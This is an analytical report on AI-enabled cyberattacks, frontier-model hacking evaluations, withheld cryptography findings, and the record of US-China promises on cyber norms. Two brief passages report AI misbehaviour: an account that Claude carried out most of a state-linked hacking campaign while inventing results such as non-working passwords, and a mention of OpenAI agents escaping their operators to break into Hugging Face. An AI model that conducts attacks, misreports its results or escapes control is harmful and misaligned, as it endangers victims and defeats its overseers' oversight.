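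Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also succeeded 73 percent of the time on separate expert-level tasks that no model could solve before April 2025.

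No defenders were watching the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated two abilities that Anthropic had presented together, one of which is writing exploits for known flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this ability, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two to three months ahead.

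Epoch was less sure about Mythos' ability to find new flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools when Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Human experts still had to sort through the results. At the security company Palo Alto Networks, about 30 percent of what Mythos and similar models reported was false at first, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

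The clearest advance was in writing exploits, the half of the work that attackers need most. Defenders can also use working exploits to confirm that suspected flaws are real and to decide which to patch first.

Other models have since caught up with Mythos or passed it. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards against hacking. On September 1, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber risk. It limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. Though neither government required it, the two companies had in effect adopted a norm of giving defenders access to dangerous abilities before the public.

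Under that norm, defenders have only until someone publishes a comparable model. The lag AISI measured in hacking skill fell to four to seven months, from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's October figure, which came from different tests, was at the upper end of AISI's newer range, so it isn't clear whether the gap is still closing.

A model's price matters as well as its skill, because criminals can try a cheap model on many victims. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, compared with an estimated $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus attempt.

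### The attacks of autumn 2026

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims. Some signatories build the models in question or sell protection against them, so they had a commercial interest in the warning, but it proved correct within weeks.

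Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers were pairing software built for red teams, which directs AI agents through an attack, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools.

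The FBI followed on December 5 with a warning of campaigns since at least October against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI published 102 internet addresses and other traces to help organizations recognize the attackers, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026).

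None of these agencies has published figures showing how large the rise is. The NCSC's latest yearly figures end on August 31, just before the rise began. That year, the center received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A week later it published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the first describes what attackers did in the autumn, mostly with cheap models and known weaknesses, while the blog post describes what the best models can now do. If open-weight models keep trailing the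 best models by about half a year, many more attackers will have these stronger abilities in 2027.

### Both governments hack

The best-documented accusation against China predates these models. In February 2024, the NSA, CISA and the FBI reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations and kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying.

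The agencies published detailed technical traces, and allied governments co-signed the findings. In three reports in 2024, China's national computer virus center called Volt Typhoon an American invention and blamed a ransomware gang for the traces. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in December 2024 that the Americans present took as an indirect admission. The intrusions are hard to dispute, but their purpose is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because learning how a water utility works doesn't require five years of access.

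In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to attack about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. It also reported that Claude had sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work. Anthropic could see the accounts and what their users typed, so it had good evidence of what happened. But it did not publish the traces outsiders would need to check who was responsible, and some security researchers complained. Chinese officials denied any involvement.

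The latest accusation is the least certain. American officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used Artex to break into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. No agency has publicly confirmed this or published evidence. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the Americans of using "cybersecurity issues to smear China" and called for new international rules. Because many groups use Artex, finding it in a network is weak evidence of who put it there.

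China has made similar accusations against the NSA. In 2022 it accused the agency of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three people they called NSA agents on a wanted list for cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent years hacking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, and that tampering with the center's systems could have disrupted finance, power and communications.

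Chinese agencies published lists of the tools and methods they attributed to the NSA, but no allied governments have endorsed their findings the way US allies endorsed the American findings on Volt Typhoon. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the time center operation, and replied that China was the most persistent threat to American networks. The strongest evidence for China's general complaint comes from NSA documents that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which described American intrusions at Tsinghua University and inside the telecommunications company Huawei.

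Neither side's denials deserve much weight, because governments don't readily admit to such work. The public American evidence against Volt Typhoon concerns preparation for sabotage, while most of what China has documented is spying. But experts widely credit the United States and Israel with Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, so Chinese officials would be unwise to assume that American hackers have stayed out of China's power grid.

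### When a finding becomes a state secret

AI has also begun to make discoveries that a government may not want shared. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, which its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One badly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand future quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

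Publication was uncontroversial then. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the internet is now choosing new ones. A weak candidate code does far less harm if somebody breaks it before billions of devices depend on it.

The next findings concerned codes already in use. On December 2 the NSA cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government and told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. *The New York Times* reported the next day that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any follow-up to small teams in close contact with the NSA. The NSA did not immediately respond when Agence France-Presse asked about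 this, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had reported them to the US government and were consulting it closely on "what to disclose and when". They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

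In a little over four months, Anthropic had gone from publishing its attacks to withholding them. This makes sense because publishing the method now would give it to attackers long before most people were safe. A company can patch a flawed browser in days, but replacing a weak code means changing it in every program and device that relies on it. Even the two companies, which are hurrying, don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027.

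The secrecy also has a side benefit for the NSA, which both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. Spy agencies store encrypted messages they cannot yet read, and an unpublished method might open some of them. There is no evidence that the NSA is using the new findings this way. Still, Chinese officials know that the agency once promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a flawed random number generator that the US standards institute NIST adopted. After Snowden's documents revealed the NSA's role, NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) retells that history and cites a December 6 Axios report that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the new work and use it to crack encryption.

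Axios also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models far more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is correct, Washington has more control over releases than the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June suggests. An American negotiator could then promise more about American models, but could hardly prove to a Chinese counterpart that the promise was being kept, because the control is secret.

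The December findings will probably also limit the exchange of testing methods that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects from the AI Dialogue. American testers could not show Chinese testers how they measure a model's skill at breaking codes without hinting at what their models had broken. They could share the remedy, and in a sense the NSA already has, because its advice to change codes faster is public and works equally well in China. Beijing may hesitate to follow that advice because China has begun to develop its own post-quantum standards, and the Dual_EC affair gives foreign governments an obvious reason not to adopt codes that the NSA recommends.

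### Limiting the capability

The most direct cyber norm would cap how well any model may hack. This would give owners of neglected systems more time to repair them, but careful defenders would lose a fast way to test their security. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

It would also be hard to cap a model's hacking ability without limiting its programming ability. To find a flaw, a model must read code and work out how it will behave in unusual circumstances, which a good programmer must also do. Companies earn much of their money from models that program well, so they would fight such a cap.

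It is also unclear what the cap would measure. Lyptus Research rates a model's hacking skill by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The Decoder reports that by this standard the best models went from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026, doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. But the result depends on how many tokens the model can use during testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. A five-hour cap would therefore permit or ban the same model depending on the token limit chosen for the test.

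Neither government could check the other's closed models against the cap, least of all the versions made for spies. By July 2025, every American intelligence agency was using frontier models widely, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Anthropic had adapted one for classified work, and the Pentagon had just awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The hurry came partly from a fear that Chinese spies and soldiers would adopt AI faster. An agency with that fear will not give up its best tool when it cannot check whether its rival has done the same.

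### Limiting the targets

A norm could restrict targets instead of models. The two governments would promise not to attack hospitals, power grids or each other's nuclear command, with or without AI. The idea has some support on both sides. In unofficial talks in 2025, American and Chinese experts proposed a mutual ban on attacking critical infrastructure. Cai Cuihong, a governance scholar at Fudan University, includes the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for nuclear command among the few subjects narrow enough for cooperation, according to AI Safety China.

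Everyone who depends on these services would gain, and neither country would have to give up a technological lead. But a spy agency would lose much more by leaving some of the three targets alone than by leaving others alone.

Hospitals are the easiest targets for governments to agree not to attack, because shutting one down brings almost no military advantage and a great deal of outrage. But the main cyber threat to hospitals comes from criminals, and a promise between governments won't restrain them unless each government also agrees to pursue gangs on its own territory.

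Agreeing to stay out of power grids is much harder, because cutting the power to a port or an air base could decide the first days of a war. Military planners want that option ready, which means getting into the grid in peacetime. If the American agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, China has already done so, and a promise to stay out would require it to withdraw. Chinese leaders would want to know that any Americans in their grid had left too. Each side would be tempted to leave a few hidden footholds in case the other had done the same.

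Restraint matters most for nuclear command systems. An intruder in a warning system may only want to listen, but the officers who discover the intrusion could take it for the start of an attack meant to stop them from firing back. Spy agencies still have a strong reason to resist a ban on entering these systems, because advance notice that a rival is preparing to launch is about the most valuable intelligence there is. A rule against only disrupting the systems would restrict the agencies less, but it would also be weaker, because the victim can't easily tell whether an intruder means to spy or to disrupt. The 2024 Lima statement does not help, because it concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons and does not address hacking the systems that carry the order.

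Victims sometimes discover an intrusion but may not know who is behind it. The NCSC says the autumn's AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. When state hackers use the same tools and open models as criminals, investigators also lose many of the habits and custom-made programs that used to help them recognize a particular agency. A government accused of attacking a hospital could plausibly blame a gang, or say that an AI agent had escaped its operators, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face.

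Such a norm would therefore work best against the most destructive attacks and would do little to stop governments from preparing them. A government might secretly keep access to a power company's network for years, but if it blacked out a city, the other side would try hard to identify the attacker and would probably succeed.

### Limiting the spread

Since May, Bessent has said he aims to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This appears to suit both governments, since they could keep their own cyber weapons while denying them to everyone else. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also calls the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors a cross-border danger. Singer describes such misuse as something "neither government can contain alone".

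Chinese companies have kept publishing weights since Bessent announced the talks. Z.ai has released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot has released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Beijing has made no promise about open weights, so these releases didn't break one, but they show how far apart the two positions are. Cai warns that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security problem. The Next Web reports that Washington's June review of frontier models has so far left out open ones, so the United States would be asking China for a restriction it has not put on its own developers.

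Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can fend off millions of attacks. SaferAI's Papadatos answers that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. The autumn's evidence supports Papadatos's view for now. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

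A norm against spreading models is the easiest of the three to check when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can see the release, download the model and test it. It would be much harder to catch a government that secretly passed a model to a friendly gang or failed to stop thieves from copying one.

Spy agencies have less reason to resist this norm than the other two, but some would still lose capabilities they value. Russian hackers have adapted and retrained open models instead of building their own from scratch, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. An agency that attacks with a model anyone can download is also harder to identify. Governments that tolerate criminal hackers who attack only foreigners would lose an inexpensive tool.

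Bessent seems to trust an American lead more than any norm. On November 20 he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, The Straits Times reported. A lead does help, since it gave the Glasswing companies months to search their software before open-weight models could do the same.

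But the United States had its lead throughout the autumn, and attackers still got into federal systems. If American victims resembled the British ones, most of the attackers came through old weaknesses that the systems' owners had not fixed. A lead in AI gives defenders more time to fix such weaknesses, but they still have to do it. Bessent's view that the American lead is the best defense also makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept the spread norm. Chinese officials who hear that view, and are then asked to stop their companies from publishing model weights, will suspect that the request is meant to protect the American lead.

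China would give up less by agreeing to delay the release of model weights than by agreeing to ban it. If a new model passed some threshold for hacking ability, its developer would first give it to Chinese and American companies that maintain important software, then publish the weights a few months later. If open models now follow closed ones by four to seven months, a three-month delay would give defenders seven to ten months. Anyone could see whether a company had published early, but the two governments would still have to agree on the threshold and rely on the developer to report honestly when its model was ready.

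The delay would hurt Chinese companies, because a model that competes by being free and nearly up to date loses much of its appeal in three months. They would want American companies to accept a similar duty, such as giving Chinese software makers early access to the next Mythos. Washington would probably refuse, because those software makers could use it to fix the flaws that the NSA exploits.

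## Have the two governments kept earlier promises to each other?

In September 2015, President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. This is the closest precedent for an AI security norm, because the promise had no legal force and keeping it depended on agencies that work in secret. Detected Chinese intrusions fell steeply around that time, but by late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise.

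### The bargain of September 2015

American officials expected governments to spy on each other for national security, but they objected when Chinese hackers took a company's designs and gave them to its Chinese competitors. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* cites an independent commission's estimate that all theft of intellectual property cost the US economy more than $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50 to 80 percent of it. Segal and Laskai caution that the effect of hacking on American competitiveness is hard to measure.

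The Obama administration built up pressure over two years. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had been stealing from companies for years. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profited from such theft. That August, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage* (Hackett, 2015) reported that the administration was debating "unprecedented economic sanctions".

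Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a top Communist Party official, to negotiate. After all-night talks, the Obama administration held off on the sanctions to avoid spoiling Xi's visit, though Fortune (2015) noted that it could still impose them later. On September 25, standing beside Xi, Obama renewed the threat and asked, "Are words followed by action?" according to the Los Angeles Times article *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015).

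The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) records the two governments' agreement that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" carried out "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The transcript in the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) shows that Xi made nearly the same promise aloud. The evidence that he accepted this agreement is therefore much better than the evidence that he accepted the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

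The sentence leaves both governments room to deny breaking it. A government that buys data from a contractor without asking where it came from can deny having acted "knowingly". Hackers who steal the design of a navigation system may want it for missiles or for a Chinese company that sells navigation systems, and only the second purpose breaks the promise. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) adds that Beijing could cite American precedents, since the United States had hacked Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. The United States says it was not trying to help American competitors, but that claim is no easier for outsiders to check than a Chinese denial.

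The two governments also agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year and to set up a hotline for complaints about slow or inadequate help with investigations. They held the first meeting on time, in December 2015. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the two sides agreed on guidelines for requesting help and planned joint exercises for the following spring.

Americans disagree about what they lost in the bargain. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, told Inside Cybersecurity in 2018 that "the U.S. didn't give up anything to get that". But the Los Angeles Times wrote in May 2026 that Washington believes, in hindsight, its cyber negotiations with Beijing put American companies at a disadvantage. The United States did give up the sanctions it had prepared, at least for a while.

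### What FireEye counted

The best-known attempt to check whether China was complying is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye used its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and data from its security products to count successful remote entries into victims' networks by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016. It found 262, of which 182 were in the networks of American organizations and 80 were in 25 other countries.

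The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) carried a Reuters report that China appeared to be keeping its pledge. FireEye was more cautious, dating the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and calling the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes".

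The decline did speed up. Between April 2014 and July 2015 the count fell by about two a month, and between July 2015 and May 2016 by about three and a half. But the last figures are probably too low, because victims often take months to discover an intrusion. FireEye's median time to discovery for 2015 was 146 days, so many intrusions from early 2016 would have come to light only after the company published its report in June.

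FireEye also saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement, though few of these cases clearly violated it. One group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company. FireEye noted that such data could serve military or commercial ends, and that nobody could tell which without seeing who used it. In several other cases the hackers had installed a way back into the network but had not been seen taking anything. The most suspicious group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016, with no apparent change after the agreement.

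Other evidence suggests that the drop was real. In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chua (2017) compared FireEye's data with other public records of attacks and concluded that the agreement had played a significant role in speeding up the decline, though it was not a turning point. American intelligence agencies, which can see more than a security company, told Congress in early 2018 that Chinese hacking continued at "volumes significantly lower" than before the 2015 commitments, according to Lawfare's *Intel Chiefs Testify on Global Threats, Cybersecurity and Elections*. They dropped that finding from their assessment a year later.

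### The American accusation and China's answer

In November 2017 the Justice Department announced charges against three people at Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble. According to the indictment, the theft from Trimble took place between December 2015 and March 2016, after the agreement, and the stolen satellite positioning technology had no military applications. Boyusec seems to have been a contractor for the Ministry of State Security, but prosecutors did not allege that the Chinese government was behind the theft, so the case did not show that Beijing had broken its promise.

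Expert opinion shifted during 2018. In April, The Strategist found fairly little evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement. In July, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said, "Most people think it's holding" (Mitchell, *CSIS' Lewis*, 2018). In September, however, researchers in Australia, the United States and Germany concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to all three countries (summarized in The Strategist, *Hacking for ca$h*, 2018).

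Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the NSA, made the accusation publicly that November, saying that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behavior had eroded over the previous year, according to C4ISRNET (2018). But he also said that compliance was not "black and white" and that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, the South China Morning Post reported.

In the main case, on December 20, 2018, the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of the hacking group APT10, with conducting campaigns from about 2006 to 2018 in association with the Ministry of State Security's Tianjin bureau. The group had allegedly broken into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries.

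Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said this activity violated China's 2015 commitment. The State Department, in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* (2018), issued the same day, expressed only concern that it had. SecurityWeek reported that Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise made to London in 2015.

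The APT10 case is stronger evidence of a breach than most of the intrusions FireEye described. The alleged victims included mining companies, banks and makers of medical equipment, and it is hard to see a military reason for hacking all of them. Prosecutors also named the state agency involved. But no court has tested their evidence, because the two men charged have not stood trial.

The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that the United States had fabricated the charges "out of thin air" and had long spied on foreign governments, companies and individuals on a large scale. She added that the Chinese government had "never in any way participated in or supported" the theft of commercial secrets, according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018). This denial is hard to believe because it also covers the years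 before 2015, when detected intrusions were at their height. It also implies that Beijing never thought the agreement required it to change anything.

Washington made little use of the procedures it had negotiated. The first Trump administration reaffirmed the 2015 promise in October 2017, at a renamed version of the dialogue, but that dialogue does not seem to have met again. In 2018, Inside Cybersecurity noted that the US government had not publicly used any of the agreement's tools to signal a violation. It complained instead through indictments and trade measures, which gave Beijing no private way to correct its conduct without appearing to admit guilt.

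### Why did the intrusions fall?

Four explanations are in circulation, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | A drop after September 2015, mainly in commercial theft | The drop began in mid-2014 but sped up around the time of the agreement |
| Fear of indictments and sanctions | A drop after May 2014, another in the summer of 2015, and a return once China faced penalties anyway | Both drops fit; the return seems to have begun before the tariffs of 2018 |
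| Reorganization of the Chinese military | A drop in PLA hacking in every country, with civilian agencies unaffected | No public count separates PLA hackers from others |
| Better concealment | Fewer detections without fewer thefts, and old intrusions coming to light later | APT10's alleged campaigns ran through the quiet years, but US intelligence agencies also saw less hacking |

The military explanation has two parts. According to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, many PLA hackers were stealing for private gain after work, with tools they had built on the job, and Xi's campaign against corruption caught them. Then, in December 2015, the PLA combined its scattered hacking units in a new Strategic Support Force and told them to concentrate on war. Commercial theft passed to units connected with the Ministry of State Security, which were better at hiding. The Christian Science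 Monitor reported that the security company CrowdStrike had noticed this "mission shift" by February 2016 and thought China's intentions had not changed. If so, the third and fourth explanations describe the same event.

FireEye's monthly totals can't show what caused the decline in hacking, though they rule out the agreement as the only cause because the decline began before it. The indictments and Xi's reforms both came shortly before the decline, so either could have started it. A count that separated PLA hackers from civilian ones, and American victims from others, would make it much easier to tell which did. Reform would have reduced PLA hacking in every country, while American pressure would have reduced hacking by both groups, mainly in the United States.

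A few details suggest that American pressure mattered. FireEye described a group that apparently stopped attacking organizations in the United States after 2014 but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Segal and Laskai report that China increased its attacks in Southeast Asia in 2015 while reducing them in the United States. A crackdown on corrupt soldiers doesn't explain why hackers would shift their attacks from the United States to other countries.

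The trade war is a less convincing explanation for the return of the hacking, because the erosion began before the tariffs. Joyce's "past year" began in late 2017, and the first tariffs from Trump's investigation of Chinese technology practices took effect in July 2018. Ross Rustici of the security company Cybereason told C4ISRNET that China had accepted the agreement for fear of sanctions and tariffs, and hacked more once Trump penalized its companies anyway. The tariffs may still have removed a reason to stop, and Beijing might have seen them coming, since the investigation had begun in August 2017.

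Most likely, Xi's reforms and the indictments started the decline, and the threat of sanctions and the agreement then sped it up. Better concealment probably made the decline look larger than it was. How much each contributed is unknown. Separating the agreement from the threat is also somewhat artificial, because the United States was threatening sanctions when Xi visited and made the promise.

### Islands and Iran

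At the same news conference in 2015, Xi spoke about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China was building artificial islands on reefs that several of its neighbors also claim. He said the construction did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". By the end of 2016, satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on the islands. In 2018 American news organizations reported that China had installed missiles on three of the islands, and in 2022 the commander of US forces in the region said China had fully militarized at least three of them.

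Chinese officials say the weapons are for defense and blame American naval patrols for militarizing the area. They can also point out that Xi described an intention and did not define militarization. The White House left the remark out of its fact sheet on the visit, so it was not among the agreed outcomes. Still, missiles on an island are militarization in any ordinary sense, and Americans who heard Xi's words as an assurance have good reason to discount the next assurance.

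That day, the two presidents also called on all parties to fully carry out the Iran nuclear deal, which their countries had reached with Iran and four other powers two months earlier. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the deal's nuclear limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles, but neither objection showed that Iran had broken it.

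The United States had made this promise to other countries too, but China had helped negotiate the deal, and Chinese companies that bought Iranian oil then risked American penalties. Washington had a legal defense, because the State Department had described the deal as a set of political commitments and not a treaty, so a new president could drop it without asking the Senate. An AI security norm would usually have the same form, and a Chinese official could reasonably question whether the United States would still honor one after the next election.

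### Purchases and blacklists

In the January 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, calculated that China bought 58 percent of the total it had promised, and none of the extra $200 billion. Part of the shortfall came from the pandemic, which stopped Chinese tourists and students from traveling, and from safety problems that had grounded Boeing's best-selling airliner. Bown also thought the targets had been unrealistic from the start.

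The deal allowed the United States to respond with tariffs if consultations failed, but neither Trump nor Biden did so over the missed targets. Washington did not open a formal investigation until October 2025, almost four years after the two-year purchase period ended, when a penalty could no longer affect the purchases.

More recently, China has complained about the timing of US restrictions. On September 29, 2025, two weeks after American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid, the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which widened the Entity List. Beijing accused Washington of spoiling the talks and, ten days later, expanded its controls on rare earths. It made similar complaints about the Huawei guidance of May 2025 and the November 2026 rule on rented computing power.

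No published commitment from the Madrid talks ruled out the Affiliates Rule, so the United States broke no written promise. But new American restrictions have now come soon before or after three important meetings. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that Washington keeps to the wording of a deal and feels free to do anything the wording doesn't cover. Americans drew much the same conclusion about China from the stolen navigation files.

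The two governments have done better at keeping the promises that Trump and Xi made in Busan in October 2025. The United States halved its fentanyl-related tariffs to 10 percent and suspended the Affiliates Rule. *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith, 2026) found that by May China had generally done the things that were easy to verify, such as suspending rules of its own, and seemed on track to buy the soybeans it had promised. Harding and Smith write for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and are deeply suspicious of Beijing, which makes their favorable findings more credible.

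China did less well at keeping promises that were harder to check. It had promised to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl. In March 2026 it announced seven arrests and the closure of more than 200 websites, but no convictions. Harding and Smith think Beijing enforces these controls in bursts and keeps them as a bargaining chip, but they credit China's police with giving the FBI "critical intelligence" for one prosecution.

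### Which promises held

The table compares these cases on four conditions that might make a promise easier to keep.

| Promise | Clear act? | Visible breach? | Penalty ready? | Same leaders? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial cyber theft (both, 2015) | Partly; depends on motive | Rarely | Yes, at first | Obama left in 2017 | Hacking fell, then China probably broke the promise |
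| No militarization of the Spratlys (China, 2015) | No definition | Yes, from satellites | No | Xi stayed | Broken in the ordinary sense |
| Carry out the Iran deal (both, 2015) | Yes | Yes | None that could hurt the United States much | Obama left in 2017 | The United States withdrew |
| Buy more American goods (China, 2020) | Yes, in dollars | Yes | Available but unused | Trump left in 2021 | Missed by a wide margin |
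| Continue the Geneva AI talks (both, 2024) | No schedule | Yes | No | Biden left in 2025 | Lapsed |
| Buy soybeans (China, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes; tariffs can return | Both stayed | On track by May 2026 |
| Suspend the Affiliates Rule (United States, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes; China can restrict rare earths | Both stayed | Kept so far |

Both governments have broken promises even when the breach was easy to see, as with the guns in the Spratlys, the American withdrawal from the Iran deal and the missing purchases. The promises that held were ones where the other side could retaliate quickly and painfully, and the 2015 cyber agreement seems to have worked best while sanctions were a real possibility.

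Seven cases are too few to prove that the penalty is why some promises held. The two that have held also had clear wording and the same leaders, so the reason could be any or all of these. They are also the newest, and they may not last, since the cyber agreement also looked like a success after its first year.

Changes of president did a lot of damage to American promises. Neither the Iran deal nor the Geneva talks survived one, although the first Trump administration did reaffirm the cyber agreement. Keeping the same leader doesn't guarantee that a country will keep its promises, since Xi was in power for every Chinese promise in the table.

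The AI commitments of September 2026 look more like the Geneva talks than the soybean purchases, because their wording is vague and neither government has named a penalty for failing to report an incident. An unreported accident, unlike a soybean sale, may leave no public trace. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, so the channel will probably need the support of an American president who had no part in creating it.

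## When would a state keep its promise without trust, and could a breach be seen?

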